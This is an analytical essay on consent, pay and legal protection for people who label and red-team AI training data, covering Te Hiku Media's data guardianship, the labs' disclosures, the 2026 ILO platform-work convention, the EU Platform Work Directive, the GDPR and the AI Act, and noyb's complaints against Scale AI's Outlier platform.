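Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected speech data and kept control of it. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language.

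The organisation regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and bases its licence on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. It decides case by case who may use the data and whether the project would benefit Māori, and it has turned down outside companies that wanted Māori speech. Because it holds thousands of recordings, it can refuse on behalf of all the speakers, whereas one speaker could do little to stop a technology company from finding someone else.

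The speed of the collection suggests that people will readily contribute to an organisation they trust, and the working speech recogniser shows that a project can succeed technically under community control. Such control requires engineers, computing equipment and an institution with enough standing to decide for others, and most refugee communities have nothing comparable. The institution could also become a gatekeeper that ignores younger or less powerful members, so individuals still need their own right to refuse.

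A community that controls one collection doesn't control the recordings already online. Te Hiku's staff noted in 2023 that OpenAI had trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. A company with access to that much speech has less need to accept a community's terms. Hawa's people might have a stronger position in one respect, because judgements about new chatbot replies can't be scraped from old recordings.

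### What the largest labs say about terms

The biggest companies publish much less about the annotators behind their products than researchers do about those behind a single dataset.

- **OpenAI.** Chalkidis found nothing about annotators in its model documents from GPT-4 onwards.
- **Anthropic.** Its May 2025 documents for Claude 4 said that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. They gave no hourly rates and did not say whether people who stop a distressing task keep their pay.
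- **Google.** The DeepMind review process is the most specific published policy of the four. DeepMind introduced it before merging with another Google research group in 2023, and the published account does not show whether it covers the people whom vendors hire to rate Gemini.
- **Meta.** It published pay rates for Community Alignment, along with a candid account of its recruitment problems. Its Llama 2 paper disclosed much less.

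A lab may understandably not want rivals to know which vendor it uses or what it is testing. But it could still publish the lowest hourly rate it allows in each country, and its rule on pay for people who stop early, without revealing either. Meta published a range of rates for work it bought through a commercial vendor without naming the vendor.

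## Labour and data-protection law on annotators' consent

A company can usually change its own policy on pay or on letting annotators stop early whenever it likes, but laws are harder to escape. Many are written on the assumption that people with little bargaining power will sign bad terms. Labour law usually limits the terms, so an employee who agrees to work for less than the minimum wage can still claim the minimum wage. European data-protection law sometimes treats the consent itself as invalid because the person could not safely have refused.

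### The new treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, voted 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, to adopt the first treaty devoted to platform work. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers paid work that a digital platform organises with the help of automated decision-making. It applies to online and in-person work, and to freelancers as well as employees. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of labour the treaty addresses.

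The convention does little to raise freelancers' pay. They must receive what their contract promises, on time and in full, with a clear account of any deductions. The convention gives only employees a right to the minimum wage, if their country has one, and governments need only "give consideration" to extending it to freelancers. If Hawa's vendor hired her as a genuine freelancer at $2 an hour, it could comply by paying her that rate.

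The convention does more for people who need to stop. It lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health, without "undue consequences". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this should protect an online worker from having to keep viewing harmful content. Hawa might persuade a court that reliving the soldiers' attack endangers her health. It would be harder to argue that a week of moderately upsetting text is an imminent danger, and the convention gives her no general right to turn down work she dislikes.

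States must also stop platforms from suspending or closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. De Stefano thinks "suspension" can include blocking someone's access to tasks, and "unlawful" can include acting in bad faith. If so, a vendor might break the law if it stopped sending Hawa photographs to punish her for refusing the red teaming. This is a generous reading, and De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. De Stefano also notes that the article on suspensions was negotiated in private, so there is less evidence than usual of what governments thought they were agreeing to.

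Before hiring people, platforms must tell them if software will monitor their work or make decisions about it. When software makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If the decision withholds their pay or closes their account, the worker can also ask for a review, and the platform must involve a human in some "appropriate" way.

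The convention commits states to respecting collective bargaining for all platform workers and to protecting refugees from abuse in platform work, but it doesn't specify how. A state can also exclude "limited categories" of workers after consulting employers and unions, so a government that wants to attract data work could try to exclude annotators.

No country seems to have announced by early December 2026 that it had ratified the convention. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) were still urging governments to ratify it on 1 December. The convention comes into force a year after two countries ratify it, so if none has yet, it can't bind anyone before December 2027. Even then, Hawa would mainly need her host country to ratify it, because each state applies the rules to platforms operating and people working in its own territory.

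### The EU directive and its missed deadline

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, was plainly written with people like annotators in mind. Its preamble mentions crowdwork platforms that hand out small tasks "such as tagging".

The directive makes it easier for people to prove that they are employees. If an annotator shows facts suggesting that the platform directs and controls the work, a court presumes that the annotator is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An annotator who wins gets the minimum wage, where the country has one, and other employment rights. Annotators could point to compulsory training, fixed prices and constant quality scores, but the platform might reply that they can ignore any task they like. That freedom to refuse makes their consent more credible but could weaken their claim to be employees.

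Freelancers also get some protection. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. Alejandra, the Peruvian annotator, was still waiting for a reason four months after her Appen account closed.

Some evidence suggests that human review would help. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Drivers in the organisation's research across a dozen countries said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. Annotators who fear losing their accounts may likewise accept distressing tasks, though these studies don't establish that.

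The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, which would help annotators who have never met compare rates. Freelancers who agree on a minimum price may breach competition law, which forbids businesses from fixing prices together. According to the directive's preamble, the European Commission considers that collective agreements on working conditions between platforms and self-employed people who work alone fall outside the EU's ban.

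Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) takes this count from a survey by the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

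Countries that are late in putting a directive into national law risk fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. But an annotator in Berlin generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until Germany passes a law to implement it. Older rules offer some protection in the meantime. In August 2026, before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

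### Annotators outside both instruments

The directive covers only work performed in the EU. Hawa could use it if she eventually settled in Milan and did the same red teaming there, but a cousin doing that work in the camp could not, even for a European vendor.

| Annotator | ILO convention | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer on a platform in Italy | Only if Italy ratifies | Covered |
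| Freelancer on a platform in Germany | Only if Germany ratifies | Mostly waiting for a German law |
| Freelancer on a platform in Kenya | Only if Kenya ratifies | Not covered |
| Office employee of a Kenyan outsourcing company | Doubtful, even if Kenya ratifies | Not covered |
| Finnish prisoner labelling documents | Doubtful, even if Finland ratifies | Doubtful |
| Unpaid volunteer | Not covered | Not covered |

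The doubtful cases depend on whether the organisation counts as a digital labour platform. An outsourcing company whose office employees are assigned work by human managers probably doesn't. Those employees should at least have their country's ordinary employment rights, so they may lose less than freelancers do when platform rules don't cover them.

Both instruments also largely omit the client that commissions the work. They put duties on platforms and require states to deal with subcontractors, but neither makes the lab responsible for annotators' wages. A lab could offer a vendor a budget that covers wages of only $2 an hour and leave the vendor to comply with the law.

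### Why European privacy law distrusts consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations use personal data only if they have a legal ground. Consent is one such ground, but people must give it freely, and the regulation's preamble treats it as invalid where a clear imbalance of power makes free consent unlikely. Annotators who fear losing work, for example, may agree to whatever the platform asks.

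The Platform Work Directive applies this reasoning to everyone who does platform work, including freelancers. Its preamble states that such people "often do not have a genuine free choice" and may be unable to refuse or withdraw consent without damaging their contract, and that platforms therefore should not rely on their consent to process personal data. A preamble guides judges but doesn't create obligations by itself, and this passage is mainly about software that monitors and manages people.

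Consent therefore carries less legal weight in some agreements than in others. If Hawa worked in Milan and agreed to let the vendor track her keystrokes, a regulator might disregard her consent. If she agreed to spend the day reading threats against her people, data-protection law would barely cover that agreement. Most people would probably think the second agreement needs more protection.

A platform can often process an annotator's data without her consent. For example, it can use her bank details to pay her because the GDPR separately allows processing that is needed to carry out a contract. The GDPR also protects some annotators whom the directive does not, because it covers the activities of companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they use live elsewhere. A refugee in Lebanon who annotated for a Bulgarian company would have rights under it.

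### Counting people who can't easily decline

The GDPR has stricter rules for personal data that others could use to persecute someone or discriminate against them, including ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. It forbids organisations to use such data unless a specific exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but there are others, such as one for scientific research with legal safeguards.

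A lab doesn't need a special legal exception to record annotators' age, gender or education, so it can check fairly easily whether it has too few people without degrees, which was the clearest gap in the early pools. Counting Muslims or gay people is harder because recording religion or sexual orientation does require an exception. Annotators' ratings can also be sensitive. Hundreds of ratings of answers about God, stored under one person's ID number, may well reveal what that person believes.

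To show that its raters are representative, a lab needs sensitive facts about them, but some of the people it most needs to count are the least able to withhold those facts. Software cannot supply the facts instead, because from recruitment onward the directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to infer ethnicity, migration status, religion, health or sexual orientation.

It also forbids them to use such systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state. A platform in the EU therefore couldn't have software score a trauma questionnaire like the South Korean one and decide who gets the red-teaming work. A counsellor who read the answers without such software might still be able to advise applicants, though processing health data would need its own legal ground.

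An anonymous survey avoids some of these problems, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data that nobody can trace to a person. But people often skip optional surveys. In Anthropic's 2022 survey, 209 of the 324 red teamers didn't answer and one was Hispanic, so the true Hispanic share could have been anything from 0.3% to 65%. The extremes are implausible, but the share could still have been several times the 1% the survey found. An anonymous survey also prevents the lab from comparing how different groups judged the same answers, and in a pool of 28 people, the only Hispanic rater could easily be identified even without a name.

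Another approach is to ensure that annotators lose nothing by declining. A commercial lab could let them skip demographic questions, as Kirk and colleagues did, pay them the same whether or not they answer, and have an outside research institute keep the answers so that whoever assigns the tasks never sees them. Consent would then be much more credible, even from people who need the income.

This works less well when the lab wants to match content to annotators from the group it concerns. Hawa can't conceal her ethnicity and also get a job open only to her ethnic group. A community organisation could recruit members and give the lab code numbers instead of names, which would keep her identity out of the lab's files, but she would still have to disclose her ethnicity to someone to earn the money.

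### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

Since 27 July 2026, labs have had another possible legal ground for processing sensitive data. The EU's AI Act already let providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, process such data to find and correct bias. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* dates to 8 July, extended this permission. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which could include ordinary chatbots.

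According to the law firm DLA Piper, a provider must meet all of the conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it after correcting the bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities had pressed for a narrow exception in January 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the result as an extended legal basis that still requires strict necessity.

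A lab could argue that it needs raters' ethnicity to find out whether a skewed pool has biased its chatbot. Evidence that models misrepresent small groups would help it show that synthetic data is not an adequate substitute. But the exception covers bias in AI systems, and a general check on who works for a vendor might not qualify. The lab would have a better case if it had found, say, that its chatbot excuses abuse of one minority and wanted to know whether members of that minority had rated such replies differently.

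The duty to delete the data also makes public accountability harder. Researchers who publish annotators' demographics, as Kirk and colleagues did, let others check their work years later. A lab relying on Article 4a would have to delete the records once it had fixed the problem, and could probably keep only anonymous totals.

Even where the exception applies, it helps the lab more than the annotator. The lab no longer has to show that she consented freely, because it isn't relying on her consent. She gets better security for her data and a limit on how long the lab keeps it, but she is no more able to refuse.

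### The complaints against Outlier

European regulators now have to consider how much weight to give annotators' agreement. On 27 October 2026 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern Outlier, a Scale platform with more than 900,000 freelancers, whose tasks include writing prompts and ranking chatbot answers. Its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

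noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alleges that Scale collects huge amounts of personal data, tracks people invasively and makes them go through biometric verification before they can earn anything. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) also reports the complaints about tracking. The case draws on a report about surveillance by AI training platforms from DiPLab, a French research group that studies platform labour. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist there, describes "a whole new type of workplace surveillance" that Europeans would find unacceptable in any other job.

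Scale has reportedly replied that contributors agreed to practices it had disclosed. No regulator appears to have ruled by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. Because DiPLab helped bring the complaints, its report isn't independent support for them.

Scale's reply relies on disclosure and agreement, which may not be enough. Telling people about tracking meets one requirement of the GDPR, but a regulator could still find that they didn't agree freely if refusing meant losing the work. Scale may have other grounds for some of what it does, such as preventing fraud. In that case, consent would matter less, and regulators would consider whether Scale needed so much data.

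The biometric check is harder to judge than noyb's description suggests. The directive bans platforms from comparing a worker's biometric data with a whole database to identify them. Platforms may still check that the person logging in is the one who opened the account, if the GDPR permits it. The directive's preamble calls for reliable identity checks because some people rent accounts to undocumented migrants or children, who are then left unprotected. But the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, so Scale would still need a special legal ground for the check.

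Of the four countries, only Italy met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, but the complaints don't depend on that directive. They rely on other European law, so if the regulators uphold them, annotators elsewhere will benefit only if Scale chooses to change its practices worldwide.

Recruiting by identity could make such checks more common, because a vendor that pays well for members of Hawa's people will want to rule out impostors. A face scan can show only that the same person logs in every day, not that she grew up hearing the threats the lab wants to understand. A short conversation with someone from her community would be better evidence and wouldn't require the vendor to keep a scan of her face.
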